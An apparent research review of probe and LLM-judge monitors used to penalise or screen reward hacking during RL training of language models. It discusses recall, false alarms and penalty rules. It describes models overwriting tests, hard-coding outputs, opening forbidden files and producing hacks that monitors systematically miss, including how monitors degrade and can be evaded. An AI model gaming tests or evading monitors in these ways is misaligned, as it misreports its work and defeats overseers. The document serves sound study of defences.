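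In the table, recall also appears to matter more than r − f alone implies. Experiments by Rad and colleagues, who trained Qwen2.5-3B on Python problems with deliberately unreliable checkers, provide some support for this. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of reward errors, compares two of those checkers with the same r − f of 0.3. The model reached 16.0% when the checker mostly erred by rejecting correct programs and 14.6% when it mostly erred by accepting wrong ones, compared with 20.8% without errors. Accepting a wrong program corresponds to missing a hack, so the gap is in the expected direction, though it is small.

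### Why systematic errors are worse

Gupta and Joshi call an error random if nothing in the response affects it except whether the response is right or wrong, and systematic if it depends on some other property, such as a keyword or the format. A model can make only systematic errors more likely, by learning to produce the property that triggers them.

Two monitors can each catch 90% of hacks before training but differ in how many they catch as training continues. If the first misses a random tenth of hacks, every style of hack earns an average reward of 0.8. If the second misses every hack followed by an explanation of the code and catches the rest, and such hacks make up a tenth of the total when training begins, they earn 3.5 every time while other hacks earn 0.5. Training then reinforces hacks with explanations, and as these become more common, the second monitor's recall falls from 90%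 towards zero.

The Qwen3 235B judge, for example, was slightly worse at recognising hacks that came with a block of explanation after the code. Such explanations appeared in 29% of hacks in the runs it monitored, compared with 5% in unmonitored runs. The correlation between the explanations and the judge's errors was only about −0.03, so they can't account for much of its failure by themselves. Wong and colleagues found dozens of other features that correlated with the judge's accuracy.

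Gupta and Joshi describe controlled experiments in which Egashira and colleagues trained a model on arithmetic tasks. With a correct checker, the model solved 85.6% of them. When the checker also accepted any answer containing the word "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%. When it instead accepted answers that opened with "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. The loss of accuracy depended on how much reward the trigger word earned and how often the model already produced it. A trigger that worked only half the time earned too little reward for the model to adopt it.

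By comparison, models can tolerate a lot of random error. In another surveyed study, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72% on a mathematics test after training with the rewards reversed on 40% of the questions, against 76% with correct rewards. But this tolerance varies between models, and Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the rewards were reversed on 30% of the questions.

A real probe's errors are mostly systematic, because it gives the same hidden states the same score every time. Such errors can sometimes help. The in-domain probe in *Steering RL Training* classified only 80% of rollouts correctly during training, yet none of its penalty runs ended in hacking, a better record than that of the 90%-accurate monitor with random errors. The researchers suggest that the probe may have been responding to precursors of hacking. For example, if its false alarms fell mainly on failed attempts to overwrite the tests,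 the penalties would have discouraged these attempts before they began to earn reward. The break-even condition counts such false alarms only as harmful.

For a real probe, r and f are measured before training, and both can change as the model's responses and hidden states change. A probe accurate enough on a benchmark to make hacking unprofitable may no longer be accurate enough a hundred training steps later.

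### Easier problems lower the bar

The solve rate can be easier to improve than the probe. Wong and colleagues built three training sets of 992 problems each and tested all the resulting models on the same held-out problems. The bar below assumes a penalty of 3.0. The last column gives the advantage of a single unmonitored hack in a group of 16 with close to the set's average number of correct solutions.

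| Training set | Solve rate before training | Bar for r − f | Advantage of a lone hack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 20% | 0.80 | +1.7 |
| Medium | 38% | 0.62 | +1.1 |
| Easy | 49% | 0.51 | +0.9 |

On the easy set, the deception probe at its loosest threshold is almost accurate enough to make hacking unprofitable from the first training step, and it would be accurate enough once the model solved a little over half of the problems. Easier problems did reduce hacking in runs with probe and judge penalties.

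Even without a monitor, training on the easier problems cut the share of runs that ended in hacking from 100% to 60% and delayed the hacking by about 70 steps. Extending the easy runs from 400 to 800 steps hardly changed the hacking rates, so the easier problems had not just delayed hacking past the end of the run. Among models that learned to hack, those trained on the easy set still solved about 4 percentage points more of the test problems.

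The break-even condition can't explain why the model stayed honest in some runs without a monitor. With no penalty, a hack on the easy set earns 3.5 and an honest attempt about 2.0, so the model should always learn to hack. But average rewards affect training only through the rollouts that the model produces. *Steering RL Training* reports that, before training, Qwen3-4B tried to overwrite the tests in 0.09% of responses. That is about one attempt every four or five steps, and some of those attempts fail. The advantage of a successful hack also depends on the other 15 rollouts in its group. It is +3.9 when they all fail, +0.9 when eight of them are correct, and zero when all 15 are. If the model quickly gets better at the problems, its occasional hacks are therefore reinforced less and less, which makes them less likely to become common.

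Exploration favours hacking on problems that the model never solves. Rad and colleagues point out that GRPO can't reinforce a behaviour that never appears among the rollouts. A correct solution that the model can't produce will never earn a reward, however large the reward is, but even a rare hack can. Removing these problems from the training set eliminates the cases where only hacks can be rewarded, without requiring a better probe.

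## What do false alarms cost?

At the start of a run, hacks are so rare that nearly every flag is a false alarm. Suppose one rollout in a thousand is a hack, which is close to Qwen3-4B's rate before training. With a batch of 256 rollouts per step, a hack then appears about once every four steps. The deception probe that Wong and colleagues used on the coding task catches 51% of hacks at its middle threshold and flags 9.6% of other rollouts. It would therefore raise an average of about 25 false flags and 0.13 correct ones per batch.

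If h is the share of rollouts that hack, r the recall and f the false-alarm rate, then

share of flags that are correct = h × r / (h × r + (1 − h) × f)

For this probe and a batch of 256, the formula gives:

| Share of rollouts that hack | Hacks flagged | Other rollouts flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.13 | 25 | 0.5% |
| 1% | 1.3 | 24 | 5% |
| 10% | 13 | 22 | 37% |
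| 50% | 65 | 12 | 84% |

Most flags are wrong until hacks make up about 16% of the batch. A stricter threshold hardly helps. At 0.85, the probe raises two false flags per batch but catches only one hack every 30 steps, so 98% of its flags are still wrong. Kimi K2.5 was the most accurate judge in the earlier comparison. If its errors were independent of the probe's, using it to check the rollouts flagged at the middle threshold would leave about one false flag per batch, but about nine in ten of the remaining flags would still be wrong.

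The first few hacks matter most because a lone hack among failed attempts gets a very large advantage. A monitor is therefore most useful early on, when its flags are least reliable.

If researchers only record the flags, false alarms waste reading time and make real hacking harder to notice. The number of false flags varies by chance from batch to batch, with a standard deviation of about 5. Hacks would have to make up about 9% of rollouts to raise the count in a single batch by two standard deviations. Averaging over ten steps lowers that threshold to about 3%, provided that the false-alarm rate stays constant. Acting on the flags does further harm, because the model then learns from the probe's mistakes.

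### Lost learning

GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, so when a monitor wrongly penalises a correct solution, the update discourages all of it, including the algorithm, the variable names and the import lines. The model learns which behaviour is penalised only through comparison across many rollouts, and false alarms add noise to that comparison.

The loss is easiest to calculate for a hard problem where one of 16 rollouts is correct, the other 15 fail and none hacks. The table gives the correct solution's average advantage at each of the deception probe's three thresholds, assuming a penalty of 3.0 and a probe that flags correct and incorrect code equally often. With screening, a flagged solution counts as having an advantage of zero.

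| Threshold | False-alarm rate | With a penalty | With screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| No probe | – | +3.9 | +3.9 |
| 0.85 | 0.8% | +3.7 | +3.8 |
| 0.48 | 9.6% | +2.6 | +3.3 |
| 0.29 | 39.7% | +1.7 | +1.8 |

At the middle threshold, the penalty removes about a third of the push towards the correct solution, and screening removes about a seventh. At the loosest threshold, each removes more than half.

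The penalty also affects groups in which all 16 rollouts fail. Without a monitor, every advantage in such a group is zero, so the model learns nothing from it. If the probe wrongly flags six of the rollouts, the penalty gives those six an advantage of −1.29 and the other ten +0.77. The model can then learn only how to write wrong code that the probe doesn't flag. With screening, the advantages stay at zero.

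In experiments, penalties reduced coding performance somewhat more than screening did. In their earlier study of the coding task, the same three researchers found that models trained with more accurate monitors were better at coding. The correlation between a monitor's accuracy and final coding performance was 0.75 with penalties and 0.83 with screening. At equal monitor accuracy, screened models solved 2.3 percentage points more of the test problems than penalized models did (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 4.3).

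Those correlations don't isolate the effect of false alarms, because a less accurate monitor usually also misses more hacks, and a model that learns to hack gets worse at coding. The penalty runs with the Claude Haiku 4.5 judge are more informative, because hacking didn't become widespread in them despite the judge's low accuracy. The models in those runs still learnt much less than those trained with the probe or with perfect labels, most likely because of false alarms.

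False alarms can also do little damage. In medical chat, Wong and colleagues screened rollouts with a sycophancy probe that flagged 48% of the non-hacks on its benchmark. The trained models agreed with the reference physician only 1.2 points less often than models trained with no monitor. Those runs also used easier questions, which may have offset part of the damage.

Penalising individual tokens instead of whole rollouts can protect the parts of a response that are not hacks. In Ustaomeroglu and Qu's scheme, a flagged token receives a reward of −4. The other tokens in a response that passes the tests keep their reward of +4, unless at least 20 tokens exceed the stricter cut-off for flagging the whole response. Five false alarms in a correct answer of 1,000 tokens would therefore leave 995 tokens with their full reward. The scheme requires a probe that can locate a hack within a response,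 which is harder to train and check than a probe that only detects one.

A monitor that stops suspicious rollouts partway through would reduce learning in another way. *Reducing Belief Deviation in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning* (2025) tested this with a different kind of stopping rule, cutting off a random share of successful rollouts at the third of up to ten turns. Cutting more rollouts lowered the average advantage of the early steps, because the success those steps led to no longer counted in their favour. The test measured advantages under a fixed model, so it doesn't show how much worse a model trained this way would have become.

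### Over-screening

Screening makes each batch smaller. A false-alarm rate of 10% shrinks a batch of 256 rollouts to about 231, and a rate of 40% shrinks it to about 154. Some groups lose so many rollouts that the remaining ones all have the same reward, so the group contributes nothing. Wong and colleagues still include screened-out rollouts in one part of the update, a term that keeps the model close to its original behaviour.

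False alarms can increase hacks' influence on training if the probe removes honest work and misses hacks. For example, if a group contains four correct solutions and one hack, all with the same reward, the hack accounts for a fifth of the push towards high-reward behaviour. If the probe wrongly screens out three of the correct solutions and misses the hack, the hack's share rises to half. If the probe instead removed hacks and honest work in equal proportion, the smaller batch would merely slow learning.

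Something similar happened in two runs of the earlier study. In one, a probe eventually screened out more than half of the rollouts, and the hacks it missed gained influence on training until the model learnt to hack. In the other, the monitor was an LLM judge that performed poorly on long responses. As the average response grew to over 1,000 tokens, the judge began screening out nearly everything, and a few missed hacks were enough for hacking to spread. The longer responses may have been a way of evading the judge, but one run isn't enough to tell.

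### Collapse into empty answers

A model that keeps losing reward to false alarms can avoid them by no longer attempting the task. Wong and colleagues call a run degenerate if the model isn't hacking and its share of correct answers falls below half the original model's. They found this in 12 of 670 runs, all on the coding task. Ten of the 12 had a monitor acting on the rewards. The other two had no monitor, so runs can also degenerate without false alarms. Both gave partial credit for each test passed, and one had no loophole to exploit.

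In one typical run, a probe penalised the model in proportion to its score for about 250 steps. Nearly all the flagged rollouts were false alarms. Then the responses collapsed within a short time. None was correct any more, none drew a penalty, and the model collected only the 0.5 for code that compiles. These are examples from several such runs, which used different penalties:

| Response | Probe score | Reward |
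|---|---|---|
| A function that returns its input unchanged | 0.03 | 0.45 |
| A line that prints "Hello, world!" | 0.14 | −0.32 |
| Nothing at all | 0 | 0 |
| An import line followed by blank lines up to the length limit | 0 | 0 |
| A partial solution that turns into random words in several languages | 0 | 0 |

These rewards are low, but other responses can earn even less. The largest proportional penalty in the study was 6.0 times the probe's score. Under that penalty, a wrong answer with a score of 0.6 earns 0.5 − 3.6 = −3.1. Even a correct solution with the same score earns only −0.1, slightly less than an empty response. With this setting, 40% of the runs degenerated, so the overall rate of 12 in 670 is a poor guide to the risk under a heavy penalty.

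GRPO makes the collapse hard to reverse. In a group where most rollouts are penalized, a few unflagged empty answers score above average, so training reinforces them. Once all 16 rollouts are empty, every advantage is zero, so the reward provides no signal toward attempting a solution, and the model no longer produces correct solutions to reinforce.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu saw an even faster failure when they used a difference-of-means probe to shape the rewards of GPT-OSS-20B. The probe flagged ordinary text as well as hacking, the reward fell to zero, and the researchers stopped the run at step 90. The probe's threshold for flagging whole responses had looked safe beforehand because it gave the same rate of false alarms per token on synthetic text as the threshold for their main monitor, RET. Neither RET nor a linear probe caused a collapse in the same set-up, so matching false-alarm rates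 on synthetic text did not guarantee similar rates in training.

Even accurate penalties can stop a model from attempting the task. *RLVP* (2026) penalises verifiable violations. When training used the penalty alone, with no reward for completing the task, success fell to zero in every run. *RLVP* recommends keeping the task reward as the main signal and pairing each penalty with credit for the behaviour that the rule requires. With a probe penalty of 6.0, by contrast, the average penalty applied early in training was close to the reward of 3.0 for a correct solution, which left little incentive to solve the problem.

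### Lost recall without a single hack

False alarms can also damage the probe. In one run, Wong and colleagues penalized rollouts that the deception probe flagged at its loosest threshold. The model never hacked, so every flag was a false alarm. The probe flagged about 60% of rollouts at the start and almost none by step 400.

When the researchers tested the probe on a fixed set of known hacks, using the trained model's hidden states, its recall had fallen from 89% to 48%. The text of the hacks was the same, but training had changed the model's hidden states for that text, an effect called representation drift. A chart of the probe's accuracy during training would show improvement instead, because when a batch contains no hacks, accuracy rises as the probe flags fewer rollouts.

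This probably happened because the penalty rewarded lower probe scores on honest code, and the resulting change in the hidden states also lowered the scores of hacks. If the model had discovered the loophole at step 401, the probe would have missed about half of its hacks. The researchers could not have noticed this from the model's responses. They could have found out only by rescoring known examples during the run.

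This is only one run, and the loosest threshold makes the effect as large as possible. A probe with fewer false alarms would create less training pressure to change the model's hidden states.

### Training without a loophole

The clearest way to measure the harm from false alarms is to use the monitor in an environment where the model can't hack. Nothing the monitor penalises there is a successful hack, so any drop in performance is a loss with no benefit to offset it. Wu and Tang ran this test with two versions of their penalty, both of which rely on the shortcut direction.

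The penalty starts from a comparison within the group. If sᵢ is the shortcut score of rollout i, then

zᵢ = (sᵢ − mean of the group's scores) / (standard deviation of the group's scores)

The penalty applies to every rollout with a positive z, meaning a score above its group's average. Some rollouts in a group will nearly always score above the average, so this method produces false alarms even when all 16 are honest. A fixed threshold could in principle penalize none of them. The standard deviation has a minimum of 0.1, which keeps tiny differences in score from producing large values of z but doesn't change which rollouts are penalized.

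The additive version deducts 2z from the reward. The multiplicative version multiplies the reward by 1 − 2σ(z), where σ is the same function as in a logistic probe. These are the pass rates after training without the loophole:

| Model and test | No intervention | Multiplicative | Additive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini, LeetCode | 15.2% | 15.0% | 12.7% |
| Phi-4-mini, HumanEval | 68.2% | 67.8% | 65.2% |
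| Llama-3.2-3B, LeetCode | 6.8% | 6.8% | 6.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, HumanEval | 48.7% | 50.6% | 48.8% |

HumanEval is a set of programming problems that the models did not train on. The multiplicative penalty barely lowered scores. The additive penalty may have lowered Phi-4-mini's scores by two or three points on both tests, but Llama's show no clear drop, and Wu and Tang consider all the differences small enough to be due to chance.

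They explain the advantage of the multiplicative version by the way it scales with the reward. It takes a lot from rollouts that earn 3.5, as hacks do, and little from those that earn almost nothing, whereas the additive version deducts the same amount from both. This explanation is incomplete, because correct solutions also earn 3.5. For a rollout with z = 0.5, the formulas give:

| Rollout | Original reward | Additive | Multiplicative |
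|---|---|---|---|
| Correct solution | 3.5 | 2.5 | −0.9 |
| Failure that compiles | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.1 |

Under the multiplicative version, a correct solution loses its whole reward if it scores even slightly above its group's average on the shortcut direction. If that had happened to half of all correct solutions, Phi-4-mini should have learnt noticeably less. Perhaps correct solutions usually scored below average and so escaped the penalty, which would suggest that the shortcut direction helps distinguish them from hacks. Breaking down the scores in these runs by outcome could confirm that they did.

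In the environment with the loophole, raising the additive penalty's coefficient from 2 to 5 reduced coding accuracy. Wu and Tang attribute this to the penalty affecting more legitimate rollouts.

### False alarms that catch attempts

Some flags count as false alarms only because of how researchers define a hack. On LeetCode problems, for example, a response that replaces the tests but also solves the problem doesn't count as a hack. In the earlier study, models trained without a monitor hacked on about 79% of the test problems and combined a correct solution with replaced tests on another 14%. A detector that flagged all of the study's responses with replaced tests, and no others, would identify tampering correctly every time but have a false-alarm rate of about 67%, since 14 of the 21 non-hacks per hundred responses replace the tests.

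A monitor can fail even without these false alarms. Wong and colleagues tested screening with perfect labels, which removes every hack from the update and nothing else. Hacking still emerged in four of ten runs.

Overwriting the tests spread through responses that the labels didn't screen out. In the group of 16 from the first section, the two correct solutions each had an advantage of +2.45 after screening removed the two hacks. If those solutions also define their own run_tests(), the update reinforces every token of that definition along with the rest of the answer. The model learns to overwrite the tests on problems it can solve, and when it does the same on a problem it can't solve, the result is a hack. Screening removes that hack from the update but doesn't penalize it. In one of the failed runs, responses that overwrote the tests but didn't count as hacks eventually made up most of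 those left after screening.

The problem takes time to develop. In the earlier study's shorter runs, perfect screening left a hacking rate of only 0.9%. A penalty with perfect labels left almost no hacking, because penalizing the overwriting in every hack also discourages overwriting elsewhere.

Jiang and colleagues advise training monitors on attempted hacks, whether or not they succeed, and their data gives a further reason to do so. It contains 150 solutions that took a shortcut and still passed the hidden tests, which the model couldn't edit. Nearly all of these added special cases for the visible inputs to a program that already worked without them. A label based on success treats these solutions as honest, although the same habit would produce a hack on a harder problem.

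A single false-alarm rate therefore combines flags on failed attempts to hack, which help prevent hacking, with flags on ordinary code, which hinder learning. Two probes that each flag 10% of non-hacks could make entirely different kinds of error, so researchers would need to report the two rates separately.

Wong and colleagues accept many false alarms in exchange for high recall, and for probes they recommend pairing this trade-off with screening rather than a penalty. Much of the burden of screening is extra computation, which a developer can buy. With a false-alarm rate of 40%, generating about 425 rollouts would leave roughly 256 after screening. Extra rollouts wouldn't offset false alarms under a penalty in the same way, because the probe would wrongly penalise the same share of them. They also wouldn't help if the probe consistently flagged one style of honest solution, because screening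 would remove that style from every batch, however large.

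## When probe flags changed the reward, did hacking stop?

Several groups have lowered rewards according to a probe's score and then measured how much hacking remained. Hacking almost disappeared in some of these experiments and fell by about three quarters in others. In the study with the most runs, hacking usually became the dominant behavior despite the penalty.

### Two studies of the same coding loophole

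*Steering RL Training* (December 2025) gave the most encouraging early result. Its probe was a logistic classifier on layer 34 of 36 in Qwen3-4B, with an AUC of 0.99 before RL training began. The researchers trained the probe on responses from models that had already learnt to overwrite the tests. They mixed three versions of the loophole and varied the test function's name so that the probe could not succeed by recognising one prompt or the text "run_tests".

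Although the probe was only 80% accurate during training, none of the three penalty runs ended in hacking, and the final models hacked on 0% of test problems. Each run contained at most three successful hacks and ten failed attempts. At the untrained model's rate of 0.09%, about 46 of the 51,200 rollouts in a 200-step run would be hacks or attempts, so the penalty made attempts rarer than before training.

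In November 2026, Wong and colleagues ran a harder test with the same model and loophole. They used the deception probe, ten random seeds and 400 steps, and deducted 3.0 from the reward of every rollout that the probe scored above the middle threshold. They counted a run as hacking once hacks outnumbered correct responses or the model collapsed into useless answers. Most runs ended in hacking, and the trained models solved slightly fewer test problems than the untrained one.

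They also compared the size of the penalties with the rest of the reward over the first 20 steps, before hacking takes hold:

dominance = average penalty / average of the other rewards

The deception probe flags about 10% of ordinary code at its middle threshold, so the average penalty is about 0.3. Responses earn 0.5 for compiling, and the fifth that are correct earn another 3.0, so the other rewards average about 1.1. Dominance, the ratio of the average penalty to the average of the other rewards, is therefore about 0.27, and doubling the penalty would raise it to 0.55. Across the monitor set-ups, higher dominance went with fewer hacking runs (correlation −0.65). Since there are hardly any hacks in the first 20 steps, dominance mostly measures how heavily a set-up penalises innocent rollouts. It predicts success because the large penalties and low thresholds that raise dominance also reduce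 the reward from later hacks.

In the same study, Wong and colleagues also trained an in-domain probe on responses from their first three unmonitored runs. They used it as a penalty in ten runs, three with the same random seeds as the earlier runs and seven with new ones. The probe suppressed hacking in both groups, although its scores degraded more on the new seeds. The 2025 and 2026 results therefore agree about probes trained on the hack itself, and the failures came from the deception probe.

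The in-domain result looks somewhat better than it is because these runs used the medium problem set, where honest work earns more reward, and some of its problems also appear in the probe's training data. The seven new seeds are the more useful test, because a run with an old seed has the problems in the same order as the run that supplied the probe's examples.

### Medical chat and biographies

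In medical chat, a response earns 1.0 for agreeing with the reference physician and 0.5 for agreeing with a patient's wrong suggestion. Penalising responses flagged by the sycophancy probe did not reduce the hacking rate. Wong and colleagues then simultaneously lowered the threshold, switched to easier questions, and screened out flagged rollouts instead of penalising them. Agreement with wrong suggestions was 22.4 percentage points lower than with unmonitored training, and about the same as in models trained without the loophole. Accuracy fell by only 1.2 points.

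That is a surprisingly good outcome for a probe with an AUC of 0.65 that flags 48% of non-hacks. The easier questions probably account for part of it. Half of the suggestions are right, so a model that always agrees earns an average of 0.75. A model that ignores the suggestions earns roughly its solve rate, 0.25 on the standard questions and 0.56 on the easier ones. The easier set cuts the advantage of blind agreement from 0.50 to 0.19 even without a monitor. Undoing any one of the three changes made the results worse, so the easier questions don't explain the whole outcome, but the probe did not produce the 22.4 points alone.

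Some false alarms may have helped. A probe that responds to agreement also flags responses that agree with a correct suggestion, which earn the full reward of 1.0. Screening removes these responses from the update, so the model gets less reinforcement for agreeing in general.

The same changes achieved little on biographies. The loophole there is a matter of weighting: the reward counts the detail score, which rises with the number of claims, twice instead of once. These are the average scores on test biographies, each on a scale from 0 to 1:

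| Training | Detail | Correctness | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| Equal weights, no loophole | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| Loophole, no monitor | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.39 |
| Loophole, ordinary probe penalty | 0.93 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| Loophole, improved probe set-up | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.37 |
| Loophole, improved judge set-up | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.55 |

The improved probe set-up lowered the hacking rate by 9 points, and the improved judge lowered it by 86.2 points. The 9-point drop may overstate the probe's benefit, because a biography with fewer claims can stop counting as a hack without being more accurate. With the probe, detail fell a little while correctness stayed at 0.11, so the models seem to have invented slightly fewer facts. The probe's recall was low during training, so about seven in ten hacks still influenced the update. Screening and the easier prompts made the probe's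 result slightly worse here.

### Advantage Modification

Wu and Tang use the name Advantage Modification for the two penalties described in the previous section. With z for a rollout's standardised shortcut score within its group, r for the original reward and α for the strength of the penalty, the two versions are

additive: r′ = r − α × max(z, 0)

multiplicative: r′ = r × (1 − α × σ(z)) if z > 0, and r′ = r otherwise

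The main experiments use α = 2 for both. Wu and Tang describe the multiplicative version as a discount, but at this strength it is much harsher than that. For any positive z, σ(z) is above one half, so 2σ(z) is above 1 and the multiplier is negative. This is why even a score slightly above the average costs a rollout its whole reward. For a rollout that originally earned 3.5:

| z | Reward at α = 1 | Reward at α = 2 |
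|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 3.50 | 3.50 |
| 0.1 | 1.66 | −0.17 |
| 1 | 0.94 | −1.62 |
| 3 | 0.17 | −3.17 |

Two rollouts with almost the same shortcut score can therefore receive 3.50 and −0.17 if they fall on either side of the average.

This arithmetic fits Wu and Tang's results when they varied the penalty strength α on Phi-4-mini. With α = 1, a hack one standard deviation above the average earns 0.94, more than the 0.5 for an honest failure, and the final hacking rate was 84.0%. With α = 2, the same hack earns −1.62, and the hacking rate fell to 24.9%. Higher strengths made little further difference. Once hacks earn less than failures, a stronger penalty mainly widens the spread of rewards, which GRPO offsets by dividing by their standard deviation.

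The results after training with the loophole were:

| Model | Hacking, no intervention | Additive | Multiplicative | Problems solved, no intervention | Additive | Multiplicative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 99.9% | 64.8% | 24.9% | 1.2% | 4.2% | 12.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 78.9% | 47.8% | 15.1% | 1.9% | 3.0% | 5.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 79.0% | 47.9% | 18.1% | 11.5% | 13.2% | 20.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.2% | 44.0% | 16.0% | 14.0% | 16.2% | 24.5% |

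The researchers measured hacking on test problems where the model could still overwrite the tests, and measured solving with the tests protected. Hacking lowered solving relative to training without the loophole, and the multiplicative penalty recovered about three quarters of that loss for Phi-4-mini and two thirds for Llama. The researchers chose α = 2 from the Phi-4-mini results, which could inflate that model's figures, but the other three models improved similarly. The researchers did not report variation between seeds.

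### Why the additive penalty fades

Besides the explanation that Wu and Tang give for the additive version's weaker results, the way z behaves suggests another. Suppose that all the hacks in a group have the same shortcut score and all the other rollouts share a lower one. If a share h of the group hacks, each hack has

z = √((1 − h) / h)

which shrinks as hacking spreads, because the hacks themselves pull up the average. In a group of 16 with α = 2, each successful hack then earns:

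| Hacks in the group | z of each hack | Reward, additive | Reward, multiplicative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.65 | −1.8 | −3.0 |
| 4 | 1.73 | 0.0 | −2.4 |
| 8 | 1.00 | 1.5 | −1.6 |
| 14 | 0.38 | 2.7 | −0.7 |

An honest failure earns 0.5. The additive penalty makes a hack worth less than a failure only when four or fewer of the 16 rollouts hack. With five or more, training favours hacks over failures again, and the penalty weakens further as the number of hacks grows. The multiplicative penalty keeps hacks below zero as long as at least one rollout in the group does not hack.

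Neither version helps once all 16 rollouts hack. Small differences in score then determine which hacks lose their reward, and about half keep the full 3.5. Training reinforces the hacks with the lowest shortcut scores because there are no honest rollouts to reinforce. Real scores also vary more than in this example, so some hacks keep their reward in mixed groups too. This could be why the hacking rates ended between 15% and 25% instead of near zero, but checking this would require the scores from the runs.

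The additive penalty would not fade if rollouts with below-average shortcut scores received a matching bonus. The penalty and bonus together would widen the reward gap between hacks and other rollouts by 2 / √(h(1 − h)), which is always at least 4, more than the 3.0 for passing the tests. Wu and Tang left out the bonus because it would reward the model for lowering its shortcut score.

They also compared the method with an LLM judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, which they asked only whether a response appeared to exploit the evaluator. Used as a penalty, the judge reduced hacking to 31.6% for Phi-4-mini and 23.6% for Llama, much better than the additive probe penalty and not far behind the multiplicative one. The multiplicative version's lead over the judge may therefore come more from its penalty rule than from its monitor. They also tried removing the shortcut direction from the hidden states while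 the model generated its rollouts, which left hacking at 72.3% for Phi-4-mini and 53.4% for Llama.

Anyone repeating this work should not take literally the paper's statement that the score comes from the prompt's last token. All rollouts in a group share that token, so their scores would differ at most by rounding errors, which could then decide the sign of z. Because any positive z cancels the reward, the multiplicative version would remove rewards from rollouts at random.

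### Penalising tokens

Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained GPT-OSS-20B with penalties on individual tokens. Their monitors, RET and a linear probe, stayed fixed throughout. With F for a formatting reward between 0 and 1, each token in a response earns

- F − 4 if the monitor scores the token above 0.5
- F + 4 if the token scores 0.5 or less, the response passes the tests, and the response as a whole is not flagged
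- F in all other cases

These are RET's cut-offs for tokens, and it flags whole responses by the same 20-token rule. The linear probe uses equivalent cut-offs on its own scale. To get each token's advantage, the method subtracts the group's average reward, giving every response equal weight whatever its length, but does not divide by the standard deviation.

Take the group of 16 again, with two correct solutions, two hacks and twelve failures. Suppose that F is 1 for all of them, that the monitor makes no mistakes, and that exploit passages make up a tenth of each hack. The average reward is 1.45, and the tokens get these advantages:

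| Tokens | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions | 5 | +3.55 |
| Failures | 1 | −0.45 |
| Exploit passages in the hacks | −3 | −4.45 |
| Everything else in the hacks | 1 | −0.45 |

The update discourages the exploit itself most strongly and treats the surrounding text like that of any other failed attempt. A detected hack also earns less reward than an honest failure, whereas the 3.0 penalty on the LeetCode task only makes the two equal.

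With either monitor, hacking stayed near zero for 720 steps in all three seeds, but it became common in the unguided runs. The researchers had doubled the usual training length because earlier work had found that unwanted behaviour can return when training continues. On 1,061 held-out problems, the guided models were also more likely than the unguided models or the original model to pass the tests without hacking. RET had no advantage over the linear probe.

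The figures count only the three exploits that the labelling rules recognise. In a separate experiment, Ustaomeroglu and Qu used RET to steer a model that had already learnt to hack, by adjusting its hidden states as it wrote. The known exploits disappeared from its final answers, but some answers contained hard-coded test outputs. The training runs could have produced such answers without raising the reported hacking rate.

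Direct loss penalties worked much less well. When the penalty used RET, the linear probe or the difference-of-means probe, hacking eventually emerged in all three seeds. A variant of RET with a different scoring layer kept hacking near zero in two seeds but failed in the third. Both versions of RET kept hacking low for roughly the first 300 steps, so they would have looked successful if training had stopped at 200.

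### A forbidden file

The most complete success comes from a task with an easy honest alternative. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, trained Qwen3.5-9B on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The model reads the numbers from a file, and the prompt gives only a range that contains the target. A second file holds the target, but the instructions forbid opening it. A solution on the nth attempt earns 0.8 + 0.2/n (1.0 on the first attempt, 0.9 on the second), and a failure earns nothing.

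With ordinary GRPO, the share of rollouts that opened the forbidden file rose from about 15% to 100% within ten updates. The researchers then penalised rollouts by probe score. They tried a logistic probe, which they trained on the original model's permitted and forbidden file requests, and a difference-of-means direction from synthetic software tasks with honest and hacked solutions. A rollout's score is that of its highest-scoring token. If s is the number of standard deviations by which this score exceeds the average of its group of 32, the new reward is

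r′ = r − λ × s

Here λ is 0.4, or less if the rewards within the group vary less than they did at the start of training. Unlike Wu and Tang's rules, this rule gives a bonus to rollouts below the average.

The penalty is very effective while the hack is rare. Suppose that 15% of a group opens the file and that the probe separates these rollouts perfectly from the rest. Each rollout that opens the file has s = 2.38 and loses 0.95, so a successful cheat earns 0.05. The other rollouts gain 0.17, so even an honest failure earns more than a successful cheat. The method has to work before the hack becomes dominant, because if all 32 rollouts cheat and succeed on the first attempt, the rewards no longer vary, λ drops to zero and the penalty disappears.

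Hacking nearly stopped in every version of the probe penalty, including one that also sent gradients through the probe's score. Opening the file became very rare within about ten updates, and by the end of training the models solved 96–98% of the puzzles without it. Penalties based on a random direction had no effect, so the result depended on what the probe measured. Removing the cheating rollouts from the update instead of penalizing them worked in only one of three seeds.

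The models' habits carried over to a similar environment with chess puzzles and a forbidden file containing the best move. The original model opened that file in 30% of episodes and solved 26% of the puzzles honestly. After ordinary training on Countdown, it opened the file in 99% of episodes and solved 1% honestly. Models trained with probe penalties opened it in at most 0.4% and solved between 48% and 71% honestly, although none of them had trained on chess.

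The Countdown result depends on the target always being the lowest number in the range. A model that notices this no longer needs the forbidden file. Fel and colleagues count such solutions as honest because they break no rule, though under a stricter definition they might count as a second loophole. Either way, the model had a permitted strategy that could earn nearly the full reward, and the earlier break-even condition is very easy to meet when honest attempts almost always succeed.

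### Why the results differ

The studies disagree partly because they define success differently. Wong and colleagues count a run as a failure if hacks outnumber correct responses, whereas Wu and Tang count hacks on test problems. After the multiplicative penalty, Phi-4-mini hacked on 24.9% of test problems and solved 12.0%, and Llama hacked on 15.1% and solved 5.1%. If hacks also outnumbered correct responses in the training rollouts, both runs would be failures by Wong and colleagues' definition.

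The closest comparison between studies is on Qwen3-4B. Wu and Tang reduced hacking to 18.1% in this model, but most of Wong and colleagues' runs with the deception probe ended in hacking. Both teams used LeetCode problems with the same loophole, rewards, learning rate and 256 rollouts per step. The main differences were the probe, the penalty rule and the length of training.

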